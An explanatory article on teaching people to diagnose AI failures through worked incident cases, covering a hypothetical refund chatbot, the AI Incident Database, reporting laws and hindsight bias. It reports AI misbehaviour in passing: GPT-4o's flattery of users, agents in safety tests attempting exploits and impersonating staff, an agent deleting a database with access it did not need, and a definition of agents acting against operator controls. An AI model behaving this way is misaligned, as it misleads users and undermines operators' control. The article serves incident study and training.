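# Training people to diagnose AI failures with worked incident cases

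## What it means to diagnose an AI failure, and how cases are used to teach diagnosis

Case-based training teaches people to find the cause of a failure by taking them through earlier failures whose causes are already known. Medical schools teach this way, and airlines and computer security teams rehearse with past or invented emergencies. People who build, run or investigate AI systems face a similar task when a system fails, because several explanations fit what they see and they have to find out which one is true. Does working through past AI incidents make them better at finding the cause of the next one?

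Six terms recur in any attempt to answer that. The examples in the table are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI incident | An event in which the behaviour of an AI system, or an attack on it, caused or nearly caused harm | A coding agent deletes a company's customer database |
| Teaching case | An account of an incident, shortened and arranged for learners | Two pages on the deletion, with the important log entries but without the cause |
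| Worked case | A teaching case that shows the steps of the diagnosis as well as its result | The same two pages, plus the investigator's path through the logs and the explanations that fell away |
| Diagnosis | Finding which cause, or combination of causes, produced an observed failure, and which check would confirm it | The agent held a password for the live database that it did not need; without the password, a rerun ends in a harmless error |
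| Near transfer | Success on a new case that has the same cause as a practised case but looks different | A trainee who practised on the deletion finds that excessive access also explains why an email assistant sent salary data to a client |
| Far transfer | Success on a case whose cause the trainee never practised | The same trainee finds that a length limit cut an allergy out of the notes that reached a medical summariser |

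The OECD counts an event as an incident only if it caused actual harm, and classes events that could plausibly have led to harm as "hazards". The definition in the table also includes near misses, because a near miss and a disaster can have the same cause and the diagnostic work is the same for both.

Whether a case tests near or far transfer also depends on how finely one divides the causes. If "excessive access" counts as one cause, diagnosing the salary email after studying the deleted database is near transfer. If stray passwords and over-broad mailbox permissions count as separate causes, the same diagnosis is far transfer. Anyone who wants to show that training carried over has to settle the list of causes first.

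### A chatbot that gives the wrong refund rule

Suppose an online shop offers refunds within 30 days of purchase. One Monday its support chatbot starts telling customers they have 60 days, and by noon the staff have a queue of people asking for refunds on 45-day-old purchases.

In the chatbot, a language model from an outside supplier writes the answers. Its input contains standing instructions from the shop (the system prompt), the customer's question, and passages that a search step has retrieved from the shop's help pages. A tool looks up the customer's order. Serving software assembles the input, runs the model and returns the text. If the engineers kept a trace, which records the system's inputs, outputs, tool calls and intermediate steps in order, they can see what passed through each part.

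Any of the following could lie behind the wrong answer.

| Possible cause | What might have happened | Check that sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Changed data | A colleague replaced the refund page with a draft for the holiday season | The refund page itself now gives 60 days, and its edit history shows a change just before Monday |
| Retrieval | The refund page is intact, but the search step now picks a page meant for another country | The trace holds a passage from the wrong page; with the right passage pasted in, the answer is right |
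| Instructions | Someone added a line about generosity to loyal customers | With last week's instructions back in place and all else unchanged, the answer returns to 30 days |
| Model update | The supplier moved the shop to a new version | The same saved input gives 30 days on the old version and 60 on the new one |
| Tools | The order lookup labels ordinary purchases as premium ones, which do carry 60 days | A lookup by hand disagrees with the order database; with the correct record in the input, the answer is right |
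| Serving software | A new length limit cuts off the end of the input, where the refund passage sits | The text that reached the model is shorter than the text the application sent; the previous release of the software gives the right answer with the same model |
| Human use | Customers have begun to ask about gifts, which the refund page does not cover | Last month's questions, put to today's system, still get the right answer |

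Reading a single trace is the first step that takes the least effort. If the retrieved passage gives 60 days, the model repeated what it received, and the engineers should check the help page and the search step. If the passage gives 30 days and the answer gives 60, they can instead check the instructions, the order record and the model. A passage that appears in the application's log but never reached the model suggests a fault in the serving software.

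The engineers then run replays, changing one part and keeping the rest the same. A language model can give different answers to the same input, so one replay of each version proves little. If the new version gave the wrong rule in 41 of 50 runs and the old version in 2 of 50, that would be evidence that the change made the error more likely.

Causes can also combine. Perhaps an expired page with the 60-day rule has sat in the search results for a year, always below the current one, and the new model version gives more weight to whatever comes last. Either deleting the expired page or going back to the old model fixes the fault, so an engineer who stops at the first fix will miss the other cause. Something similar happened in April 2025, when an OpenAI update made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), OpenAI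 suspected that several training changes that "had looked beneficial individually" may have caused the problem together. In a simpler case a month later, xAI traced its Grok chatbot's off-topic remarks about South Africa to a modified system prompt, which belongs in the "instructions" row of the table.

Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of such incidents into system factors (training data, learning methods, system prompt, surrounding code), contextual factors (the task, the tools, the available information) and cognitive errors (visible lapses in observing, understanding, deciding or acting). Cognitive errors are the most immediate cause, but in their account these errors arise from the system and the context, so a diagnosis has to go further than "the chatbot misread the policy." In one of their examples, which resembles the shop's, a support agent usually checks a customer's order history,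 but a limit on the number of requests sometimes blocks the lookup, and the customer gets generic advice instead. To the customer, the model seems careless, but an investigator with the tool's error records can see that the request was blocked.

Much of diagnosis depends on what someone saved beforehand. Ezell and colleagues match each kind of cause to evidence that could test it, such as change logs for system factors and tool errors for contextual ones. A model's written reasoning can provide evidence about all of them, though it does not always reflect how the model reached its answer. The evidence may also be unavailable. Ezell and colleagues note that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the companies stored nothing.

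### How medicine, aviation and security use cases

In medicine, the usual form is a written patient case that gives the complaint, history and examination findings, often in the order a doctor would have learned them. The learner proposes a diagnosis, names the test that would distinguish it from the alternatives, and compares the answer with the established diagnosis. Of the three fields' methods, this one is closest to the shop's problem because the learner has to commit to a cause.

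Airlines can turn an accident report, in which investigators set out the sequence of events and the factors behind it, into a simulator session. The US Federal Aviation Administration gives operators guidance on designing such sessions in *Flightcrew Member Line-Operational Simulations* (2015). Britain's Civil Aviation Authority recommends accident reports as a realistic starting point for the scenarios, in a passage reproduced in the reference article *Line-Oriented Flight Training*. Crews practise more than fault-finding in these sessions. The British authority describes managing the flight deck through ordinary difficulties and emergencies, which a crew can do well without learning why a component failed.

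Security teams favour the tabletop exercise, a guided discussion in which a group says how it would respond to an invented incident as it unfolds. In the format that the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2023) sets out for planners, a facilitator first describes a general setting and then gives the group scripted updates.

### Who would take the training, and why the question is live

The likely trainees are engineers, incident responders, evaluators who test systems before and after release, and outside investigators, who need to learn different things. Robert Saul, who runs the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, writes in an abstract in NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* (2026) that responders need to know failure modes with no equivalent in ordinary computing, such as a drift in a model's behaviour that sets off no alarm. He adds that the machine learning engineers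 who know the models "may never have participated in an incident response before". In the same collection, Violet Turri of Carnegie Mellon University writes that AI incident records often rest on second-hand accounts and leave out information about the systems, which limits what engineers can learn from them.

The collection comes from a workshop that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held on 14 May 2026. The government had told NIST, in its AI Action Plan, to bring AI into the standards and practices of incident response teams, and NIST invited developers, responders, academics and operators of critical infrastructure to help. At the opening, Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, proposed two categories. "AI under attack" covers attempts to compromise the security of an AI system, for example by poisoning its data or stealing the model. "Misuse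 or malfunction" covers harm from the use or failure of a system whose security is intact, such as help with a crime, invented facts, or flattery that feeds a user's delusions. NIST planned one workstream to update its cybersecurity guidance for attacks on AI and another to write recommendations for misuse and malfunction.

Sorting an incident into these categories already requires some diagnosis. The shop's chatbot gives the same answer of 60 days whether a colleague uploaded the wrong draft, which is a malfunction, or an intruder altered the page, which is an attack. A security team may suspect an intruder out of habit. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026), presented at the workshop for the technology investor In-Q-Tel, includes a 2021 analysis of 169 publicly reported incidents, 95% of which involved no attacker. Those incidents date from 1988 to 2021, before chatbots and agents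 were in wide use, so the figure is a poor guide to today's proportions.

At the workshop, Sean McGregor, who directs the AI Incident Database, a public collection of incident reports, divided incidents into three groups: accidents and failures, security incidents, and misuse. This division is more useful for diagnosis because it separates failures, such as a model inventing a refund rule, from misuse, such as a model helping a criminal, where the model may have worked exactly as its developers built it. McGregor also pointed out that the boundary between misuse and security incidents depends on the model's safeguards. If a hosted model complies with a request it is supposed to refuse, the misuse becomes a security incident, and there is a fault to diagnose.

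According to the Technology Policy Institute's (2026) summary of public filings, Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that existing federal definitions do not suit cases where an authorised agent causes harm. For example, if the shop allowed its chatbot to pay refunds and it paid the wrong ones, there would have been no break-in.

In October, NIST, NSA and CISA issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. NIST now writes "super intelligence" (SI) where its workshop slides had "AI". The document defines an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. An action that an attacker induced through hidden text does not count as uninstructed,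 so here too an investigator needs to know the cause before applying the label. The practices include running drills and simulations and, separately, collecting, retaining and analysing evidence.

NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces the 2 November release of the report on a workshop that drew more than 400 participants. The announcement lists future work including revised response guidelines, resources to help model developers prepare, and better evidence collection, but it does not mention teaching people to find causes. A week later, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, open for comment until 18 December. The taxonomy could give trainers a shared vocabulary for attacks, though not for the ordinary malfunctions in the shop's table.

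### Awareness, coordination and finding the cause

Training built on incidents can serve different aims, which the word "preparedness" tends to obscure. One aim is to teach people that harms happen. An engineer who reads fifty reports of chatbots inventing company policies will take the risk more seriously and may test for it before launch, but will not have practised working out whether a failure came from a retrieval fault or a model update.

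Another aim is to coordinate a response by deciding who may switch the system off, whom to notify, and what to tell customers. CISA's first exercise on AI incidents had this aim. SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise* describes participants spending four hours on a simulated attack, looking for ways to share information and work together. A group can do this well, and often must, before it knows the cause. Brennen warns that understanding why an AI system failed can take weeks, and recommends that every system have a short-term containment plan for that period before it is deployed. The shop could replace the chatbot's refund answers with a fixed text on Monday afternoon and start looking for the cause on Tuesday.

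The opening question is about finding the cause, which cybersecurity guidance already treats as separate work. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) has separate entries for awareness and training, for managing the response, and for analysis, which establishes the sequence of events and the root cause. NIST also acknowledges that a thorough investigation may delay the return to normal operations. If the shop's engineers restore last week's page, instructions, model and software all at once, the wrong answers will probably stop, but unless someone saved Monday's versions, nobody will be able to find out which change caused them.

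## What public records of AI incidents say about causes

A worked case needs an established cause, because the trainer has to show learners what the investigation should conclude. The online shop's engineers could establish the cause of their chatbot's failure if they kept Monday's versions. A trainer who wants cases from many organisations depends on accounts published by those organisations, journalists and official investigators. Most of the people who wrote these accounts never had access to the system that failed.

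### The AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database, run by a US nonprofit called the Responsible AI Collaborative, separates reports from incidents. Atherton and McGregor (2026) explain in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* that a report is a source document, such as a news article or a court filing. An incident is the editors' own short account of the event behind one or more reports.

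Each incident has a title, a date, a description of about 500 characters, and fields for the alleged developer, the alleged deployer, the harmed parties and the systems involved. There is no field for the cause. An entry on the shop's chatbot could list the shop, its supplier and the customers who lost money, and be complete without recording whether the refund page or the model was at fault.

Before editors accept an incident, they ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. Atherton and McGregor warn that the system's involvement does not prove it had a technical defect. They also tell editors to leave out technical claims that the sources do not establish.

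Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database. The editors prefer to base a new incident on a regulator's notice, court filing, official investigation or company disclosure, then on independent journalism. They accept a social media post if it is the only direct evidence. The database's *About* page lists two incident editors, Daniel Atherton and Sean McGregor, and credits Atherton with contributing 902 new incidents, about half of all incident numbers issued so far.

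The database has so few editors that their interests shape the collection. It added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, including a cluster from Kosovo. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) explains that this cluster came from a deliberate search of local coverage and does not measure how often harm occurs there. Atherton classifies 76 of the 148 incidents as scams, political influence operations, sexual imagery, or other misuse of synthetic media and people's identities. Most of these are cases of misuse and may have no fault for an engineer to find. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) reports a similar pattern in 499 publicly reported incidents, where the most common causes lay in how people used the systems.

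The editors usually exclude failures that a built-in safeguard stopped. A robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power counts as a near miss, but one that detects the abnormal movement and shuts itself down does not. The editors also normally exclude errors that occur only in testing. These exclusions make sense for a record of harm, but they remove cases in which engineers are likely to have had good logs and time to find the fault.

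Published figures for the size of the AI Incident Database conflict, partly because some count reports as incidents. In mid-November 2026 the highest incident number on its home page was 1828. The true total is probably a little lower, since editors retire a number when two entries describe the same event. There are far more reports than incidents. *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026), a set of slides, gives 6,173 reports as of May. The website Globaia credits the database with over 5,000 "entries", apparently meaning reports, because *Funding the AIID* (McGregor, 2026) gave "over 5,000 incident reports" in January. The OECD's separate monitor lists about 18,935 incidents and hazards, but it uses a different method, compiling its list from news articles.

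### Inferring a cause from the outside

Since the entries lack a cause, people who work on the database have tried to add one. Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, proposed labelling each incident with the system's goal, the method behind it and the technical cause of the failure. An annotator works in this order:

1. Read the reports and label the goal, such as translation or face recognition. Press coverage nearly always makes this clear.
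2. Look up earlier incidents with the same goal and see which methods annotators recorded for them. Combine this with specialists' knowledge of how such systems are built, and label the method, for example a transformer network. Outsiders can often work this out.
3. Narrow the earlier incidents to those that also share the method, see which causes annotators gave them, and use expert judgement to label the likely cause. One possible label is "concept drift", which means that the world has changed since the system's training.

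The annotator attaches passages from the reports to each label, explains the choice in a comment, and marks the label "known" or "potential". The AI Incident Database's *GMF* page, which describes the goals, methods and failures taxonomy, defines "known" as almost certainly true and "potential" as probably true.

Pittaras and McGregor use incident 72 as their example. In 2017 Facebook's software translated a Palestinian man's "good morning" as "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, no Arabic-speaking officer read the post before the arrest, and police found the accompanying photo threatening because it showed the man next to a bulldozer. They released him once they noticed the mistake. The table shows how much an annotator can infer from that press report. Only the goal label comes from the paper; the other entries illustrate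 how the marks work.

| Layer | Evidence in the press report | Mark it could support |
|---|---|---|
| Goal: translation | Facebook translated the post automatically | Known |
| Method: neural machine translation | Facebook had announced a move to this method in August | Known, if it had already reached this pair of languages; otherwise potential |
| Technical cause: for instance, too few examples of the local dialect in training | A one-letter difference between the two phrases, but no information about the training data | Potential at best |

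Only Facebook could have confirmed the cause, by running the sentence the man wrote through the 2017 system, then changing the training data or the model and running it again. The taxonomy also covers only technical causes, so it has no label for the police acting on an unchecked machine translation, which a proper diagnosis of the arrest would include.

In the first 41 incidents that Pittaras and McGregor annotated, 51% of all labels were only "potential", even though the labels for goals are usually certain. The average incident received 3.8 causes. Some failures do have several causes, but without a check to separate them, a list of four is closer to a list of possible causes than to a diagnosis. Errors can also build up as the method is used, because annotators consult earlier cause labels, many of which are inferences. A wrong guess about one translation failure can make the same guess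 look more plausible for the next.

Even the "known" causes can be too broad to teach from. The most frequent one on the AI Incident Database's taxonomy page is "generalization failure", with 68 incidents. The term means, roughly, that a system did badly on cases unlike those it had learned from, and an engineer would still have to find out why. "Limited dataset" is more specific and suggests something to check, but it is the most frequent of the "potential" causes, with 26 incidents. The labelled incidents also lean towards older technology, with 37 involving autonomous driving and 24 face recognition, compared with 18 involving chatbots.

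### What editing cannot recover

In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues reviewed a collection that then held more than 750 incidents, 188 of them labeled using this taxonomy. Several of the difficulties they found are relevant to training.

Some incidents last for years, and a system can go through several versions in that time, so early and later harms may have different causes. For example, Dutch authorities wrongly accused families of benefits fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm, and it is unclear when the faulty components entered the process.

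Other incidents, including car crashes, recur in large numbers. Crashes involving the same car model can have different causes, such as sudden braking on a motorway or a misread stop sign, but reports often group them without the technical details needed to tell them apart. Measuring near transfer requires two cases that look different but have the same cause. These reports are hard to use for that because two similar crashes may have different causes.

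Paeth and colleagues also distinguish between facts that outsiders cannot get and facts that nobody can get any more. A company may know which model version it ran and keep that to itself. But if it never logged the inputs, or someone destroyed the logs, even a legal duty to report will not recover the evidence. They still support keeping incident records, since aviation and cybersecurity have gaps too, and they favour recording how certain each finding is.

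*The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, takes a more favourable view of the database, describing it as a source on how harms came about as well as on which harms occurred. The records on incident 72 partly support this view. They give a fairly full account of how the wrong translation led to the arrest, and a trainer could use them to teach why someone should check a translation before acting on it. They don't explain how the Arabic sentence came to be mistranslated, which is what an engineer would need to know.

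Language models can now classify incidents in bulk, but their classifications are based on the same incomplete reports. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to sort 1,600 incidents from the database by risk, harm and severity, and its page for single incidents also lists "possible causes identified by the model". The group warns that reporting is voluntary, the reports vary in quality and detail, and the sample is biased. Its staff have spot-checked classifications but have not completed a systematic validation, and they advise readers to treat patterns as indicative.

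MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a first, small validation of incident classification by language models. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research classified ten incidents separately and then agreed on a set of answers, which the team compared with those of eight language models. Before that discussion, the reviewers' agreement was only 0.31 on severity of harm and 0.56 on risk level under the EU AI Act, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With revised instructions, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 matched or beat the reviewers' agreement with each other on all five classifications, though the team had developed the revisions on the same ten incidents.

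Every model did well on the "causal" classification, which records the stage of the system's life in which the harm arose and whether anyone intended it, not why the system failed. The reviewers could use only the reports, so the study measured whether people and models interpreted a report the same way, and they could agree completely on an explanation that someone with the company's logs could disprove.

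### Company reports, crash investigations and agent traces

Companies' own post-incident reports can come much closer to a worked case, because the companies have the logs and can run replays. Anthropic's 2025 report on a period of degraded answers from its Claude models traces the problem to specific bugs in the serving infrastructure. OpenAI's account of the flattering GPT-4o update, described earlier, is less definite and lists several training changes as possible causes. In both cases, readers get the company's conclusion without the models and data they would need to test it. Companies also choose which failures to write up. McGregor points to the tension between safety data and product liability. A company needs a catalogue of its failures to improve the product, but the same catalogue could help someone who sues over it.

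Some incident reports come from the organisation affected. Incident 1828, listed on the AI Incident Database home page, is based on an account by the research group Epoch AI. During safety tests run by the company Trajectory Labs in October 2026, AI agents attempted exploits on Epoch's website and impersonated its staff. Epoch could describe what reached its site and employees, but it named no models or developers because it had not independently verified which ones were involved. A diagnosis would also need the agents' instructions and traces from Trajectory Labs.

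Official investigations can cover both a system's technical failures and those of the people and company operating it. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) obtained the car's data and published its analysis in 2019. The software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", discarding her earlier positions each time, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians outside crossings. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road while looking at a phone, and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures and poor oversight of its drivers among the contributing factors.

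The Board's investigation of the Uber crash is the closest of these sources to a ready-made worked case. A learner can follow the recorded sequence second by second, find the software faults and then ask why the human backup also failed. But the Board did not publish Uber's code, so a learner cannot change the tracking rule and replay the crash. Such investigations are also slow and rare. When a self-driving bus hit a stone wall in the Japanese city of Toyooka on 9 November 2026, the city's notice, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, listed the cause as "Unknown (currently under investigation)". Under the database's rules, editors add any later finding to the same incident as a further report, so it is worth trainers checking old entries for new documents.

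Published agent traces offer more detail about the failure. Most that researchers release come from test tasks, and they often include the agent's instructions, each tool call, the output and the final score. A learner can find the step at which an agent opened the wrong file and see how the error spread. Traces from real customers are much rarer because they can contain private data and business secrets. A low score doesn't show why the agent failed, so unless someone has annotated the cause or planted the fault, the trainer has to diagnose the run before using it. Without access to the model or its training data, the trainer may be able to identify only the step where the run went wrong, not what caused the agent to take it.

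### Whether reporting rules ask for a cause

New reporting duties could in principle fill the gap, but the main ones send information to authorities and make little of it public. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The report must give the date, why the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use of the model, but need not give a root cause. The law exempts these reports from public-records requests and instead provides for anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027.

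The EU AI Act, whose duties take effect in stages, requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities and then investigate them (Article 73). Until it has informed the authorities, a provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. For the most capable general-purpose models, the Act requires developers to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, and the accompanying voluntary code of practice calls for a root-cause analysis that includes the inputs and any failed safeguards. These analyses are close in content to a worked case, but neither the Act nor the code requires their publication. The OECD's 2025 common reporting framework is voluntary, so it cannot oblige a company to find a cause or disclose one.

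In aviation, the duty to report comes with an independent investigation. Under the international rules, investigators have access to the wreckage and flight recorders, they aim to prevent accidents rather than assign blame, and the investigating state publishes the final report. Pittaras and McGregor open with this contrast. According to the AI Incident Database's criteria page, aviation's habit of continual self-examination is partly responsible for an 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970. Better aircraft and training also contributed to that fall, so it does not measure the value of publishing causes.

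US law also partly addresses the liability problem in aviation. It keeps the NTSB's accident reports out of evidence in civil suits for damages, so the Board can publish its view of the cause without either side using the report in court. The Board could examine Uber's software because a car had killed someone on a public road, but it has no such role when a chatbot makes up a refund rule.

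## What is lost when an incident is shortened into a teaching case

The full record of an AI incident is rarely suitable for a classroom. It can contain thousands of chat messages, test results, customer complaints and abandoned theories, most of which turn out to be unrelated to the failure. The trainer who shortens it usually knows the cause by then, so the clues that led nowhere seem the obvious things to cut. But an engineer diagnosing a new failure spends much of their time on clues like those.

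OpenAI's April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter users is useful for seeing what a teaching case leaves out, because the company published two explanations of the incident and journalists later interviewed people who had worked there.

### One incident at three lengths

A one-sentence version could read, "OpenAI trained ChatGPT on users' thumbs-up ratings, which taught it to flatter them, and the company had to withdraw the update."

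A paragraph-long case can explain the mechanism. During training, a model's answers receive scores from several sources, called reward signals, and the model becomes more likely to give answers that score well. In an update to ChatGPT, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed ChatGPT's memory and the freshness of its data. Together, these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. None of the tests before release measured flattery. The company released the update on 24 and 25 April, received many complaints, and began returning users to an earlier version on 28 April.

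People at OpenAI learned these facts in a different order, mixed in with many others. The longer account below combines OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) with *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), for which the New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former employees.

In March, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who felt ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. OpenAI's investigations team was searching for problems such as fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for signs of psychological distress, so the company could not see how common such conversations were.

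Engineers were meanwhile building many candidates for the next update. They picked the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety tests and tried these on small groups of users. Users preferred the answers of one candidate, known internally as HH, and came back to it more often. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone then tried HH by hand and thought it felt off. The company had to weigh good user results against a few people's impressions, and it released HH at a time when how often users returned had become an important measure for the product team.

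Complaints began right away. One user asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it "has potential". Staff watched the feedback over the weekend and by Sunday were sure the behaviour was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began the rollback and met to work out what had caused the problem.

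OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on Tuesday, gave a single explanation, that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. By Friday the company thought several changes might have combined to cause the flattery, and called this an early assessment. It had seen the memory feature make flattery worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

The rollback did not end the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version, from late March, was among those Altman had publicly called too flattering. OpenAI kept it because an earlier version would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. A case that covers only 24 to 28 April suggests that the update introduced the fault and the rollback removed it, but the March emails make that doubtful.

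The two sources also disagree about the testers. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the journalists that the tone team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Learners given OpenAI's account have to interpret a vague unease, while those given the employees' account see a correct warning that the company overruled. The employees' version teaches more about management than about diagnosis.

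### What each cut removes from the exercise

| In the long account | In the sentence | In the paragraph | What a learner cannot practise without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant signals, such as good scores on maths and coding | Absent | Absent | Deciding which evidence to pursue |
| Doubtful explanations, such as the memory feature | Absent | Present as a cause, without the doubt | Finding a check that could rule a suspect out |
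| Order of discovery | Absent | Mostly absent | Acting before the cause is known, and revising a first theory |
| Interacting causes | Absent | Present | Looking for a second fault after finding the first |
| Organisational pressures, such as the weight given to return rates | Absent | Absent | Asking why a warning had no effect |

A learner who reads the paragraph already knows that something is wrong, that they should look at training, and that the ratings matter. They only have to explain how ratings could lead to flattery. That is worth practising, but it comes last in a real diagnosis. OpenAI's staff first had to notice a fault while their scores looked good, and then work out which of many changes to suspect.

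Even the long account leaves out how often the same signals appear when nothing is wrong. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, but it did not report how often testers had felt uneasy about one that turned out well. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5 updates in 100 have a serious fault, and that testers feel uneasy about 4 of those 5 and 19 of the 95 sound ones. Only 4 of the 23 updates they doubted, or about one in six, would be faulty. At those odds, it would make sense to delay a release for a day and test for whatever bothered them, but not to cancel every update that someone dislikes. A course made up entirely of failures would lead learners to trust unease far too much, because they would only ever see it come before trouble.

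Dekker, a researcher on accidents and human error, argues that organisations have "messy interiors" whether or not they are heading for an accident. An investigator who looks for ignored warnings and skipped procedures after a failure will usually find some.

OpenAI's accounts contain few explanations that staff considered and rejected. A later incident at Anthropic provides a better example. In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code, the company's programming agent, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes. On 4 March, the company reduced how much the agent reasoned by default. On 26 March, it introduced a bug that made some sessions repeatedly delete the agent's earlier reasoning. On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep answers short, which made the agent's code worse. Each change affected different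 users at different times, so the combined effect looked like a broad but inconsistent decline.

One user, benvanik, already suspected a different change, which hid the agent's reasoning from users. For *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, benvanik used Claude to analyze 17,871 blocks of reasoning and 234,760 tool calls from past sessions, and found that the decline in quality coincided with that change. An Anthropic engineer who posts as bcherny replied that the change affected only the display. Saved transcripts no longer contained the reasoning, so an analysis of them could mistake hidden reasoning for missing reasoning. The engineer instead pointed to two other changes, including the lower default, but benvanik was not persuaded. The engineer's reply was also incomplete because it did not mention the deletion bug, which Anthropic had not yet fixed.

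Anyone shortening this incident would be tempted to drop the theory about hidden reasoning, because Anthropic found other causes. Learners would then lose the chance to work out that the transcripts would look much the same even if the theory were false. They would also lose the chance to propose a better check, such as turning a display of the reasoning back on, which users could do, and seeing whether the quality recovered.

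### Knowing the cause changes which facts look relevant

A trainer who knows the cause will find it hard to judge which facts looked important beforehand. Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an outcome foreseeable once it is known. Kellogg School of Management (2012) summarises a review by Roese and Vohs that distinguishes three forms: misremembering one's earlier opinion, believing the event had to happen, and believing one could have seen it coming.

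The classic experiments are in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper. Fischhoff gave students in Israel passages of about 150 words on events they were unlikely to know, such as the 1814 British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal. Each passage came with four possible outcomes. In each of six versions of the first experiment, Fischhoff randomly divided the students into five groups. One group read only the passage. The other four also read a final sentence saying that one of the outcomes had happened, with a different outcome for each group, so three of the four read a false ending. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the passage, and rated how relevant each fact in it was.

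In all 24 comparisons, students who had read that an outcome happened gave it a higher average probability than students who had read no ending. The difference averaged 10.8 percentage points and ranged from 3.6 to 23.4. In one version, students who had read no ending gave the British a 33.8% chance of victory, while those who had read that the British won gave them a 57.2% chance.

The relevance ratings matter more to someone writing a case. One fact in the passage was that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who believed the British had won rated its relevance at 5.78 on average on a seven-point scale. Those who believed the Gurkhas had won gave it 4.11, and those given no ending gave it 4.28. A case writer who chooses which facts are relevant enough to keep is making the same kind of judgement, knowing how the incident ended.

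Trying to ignore the ending did not help much. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked 80 students to answer as they would have if they had not known what happened. Knowing the ending still raised the probability they gave it by an average of 9.2 points. In a third, 94 students guessed how other students without an ending had answered, and those who had read one overestimated by 8.7 points. Neither figure was statistically significantly lower than the 10.8 points in the first experiment.

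Knowing the outcome also changes what people remember. Fischhoff describes another study in which people estimated the chances of various events before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. Weeks or months later, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to the events they believed had happened. In the disagreement about OpenAI's testers, employees who spoke to reporters months after the release may likewise remember their warning as clearer than it was, and the company's own account also dates from after the complaints. The messages in the Slack channel would be better evidence than either account, because people wrote them before they knew the outcome.

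Attempts to repeat the 1975 experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a register of replications, lists two failures and one success. Seda and colleagues concluded in 2025 that the original result had low replicability. Chen and colleagues, with 890 participants in 2021, reproduced the second experiment, in which people try to ignore the ending. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain. Fischhoff's participants were students reading history and therapy cases, so an engineer reading logs from a familiar system may be more or less prone to the effect.

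*Reconstructing human contributions to accidents* (Dekker, 2002) discusses how hindsight can distort a real record, using the report on an airliner that flew into a mountainside near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The investigators decided that the crew had been in a hurry, and supported this with remarks taken from more than half an hour of conversation. The captain had asked the first officer to keep up the speed in the descent, and ten minutes later the first officer said they would "have to scramble to get down". Dekker objects that each remark had its own context and that the crew's understanding changed in between. Putting the remarks side by side makes the flight seem simpler than it was. A trainer could do the same with the GPT-4o update by putting the March emails next to the testers' doubts and leaving out the weeks of ordinary work between them.

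Dekker also distinguishes data that were available from data that people could have noticed, given everything else they were doing. The aircraft's instruments showed that it was turning the wrong way. An investigator who points this out has still not explained why two trained pilots missed it. Teaching cases can hide this difference without stating anything false. If a case gives five facts and one is the decisive error message, learners will notice it, but the engineer may have had it on a screen with 400 other messages.

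### Where the explanation stops

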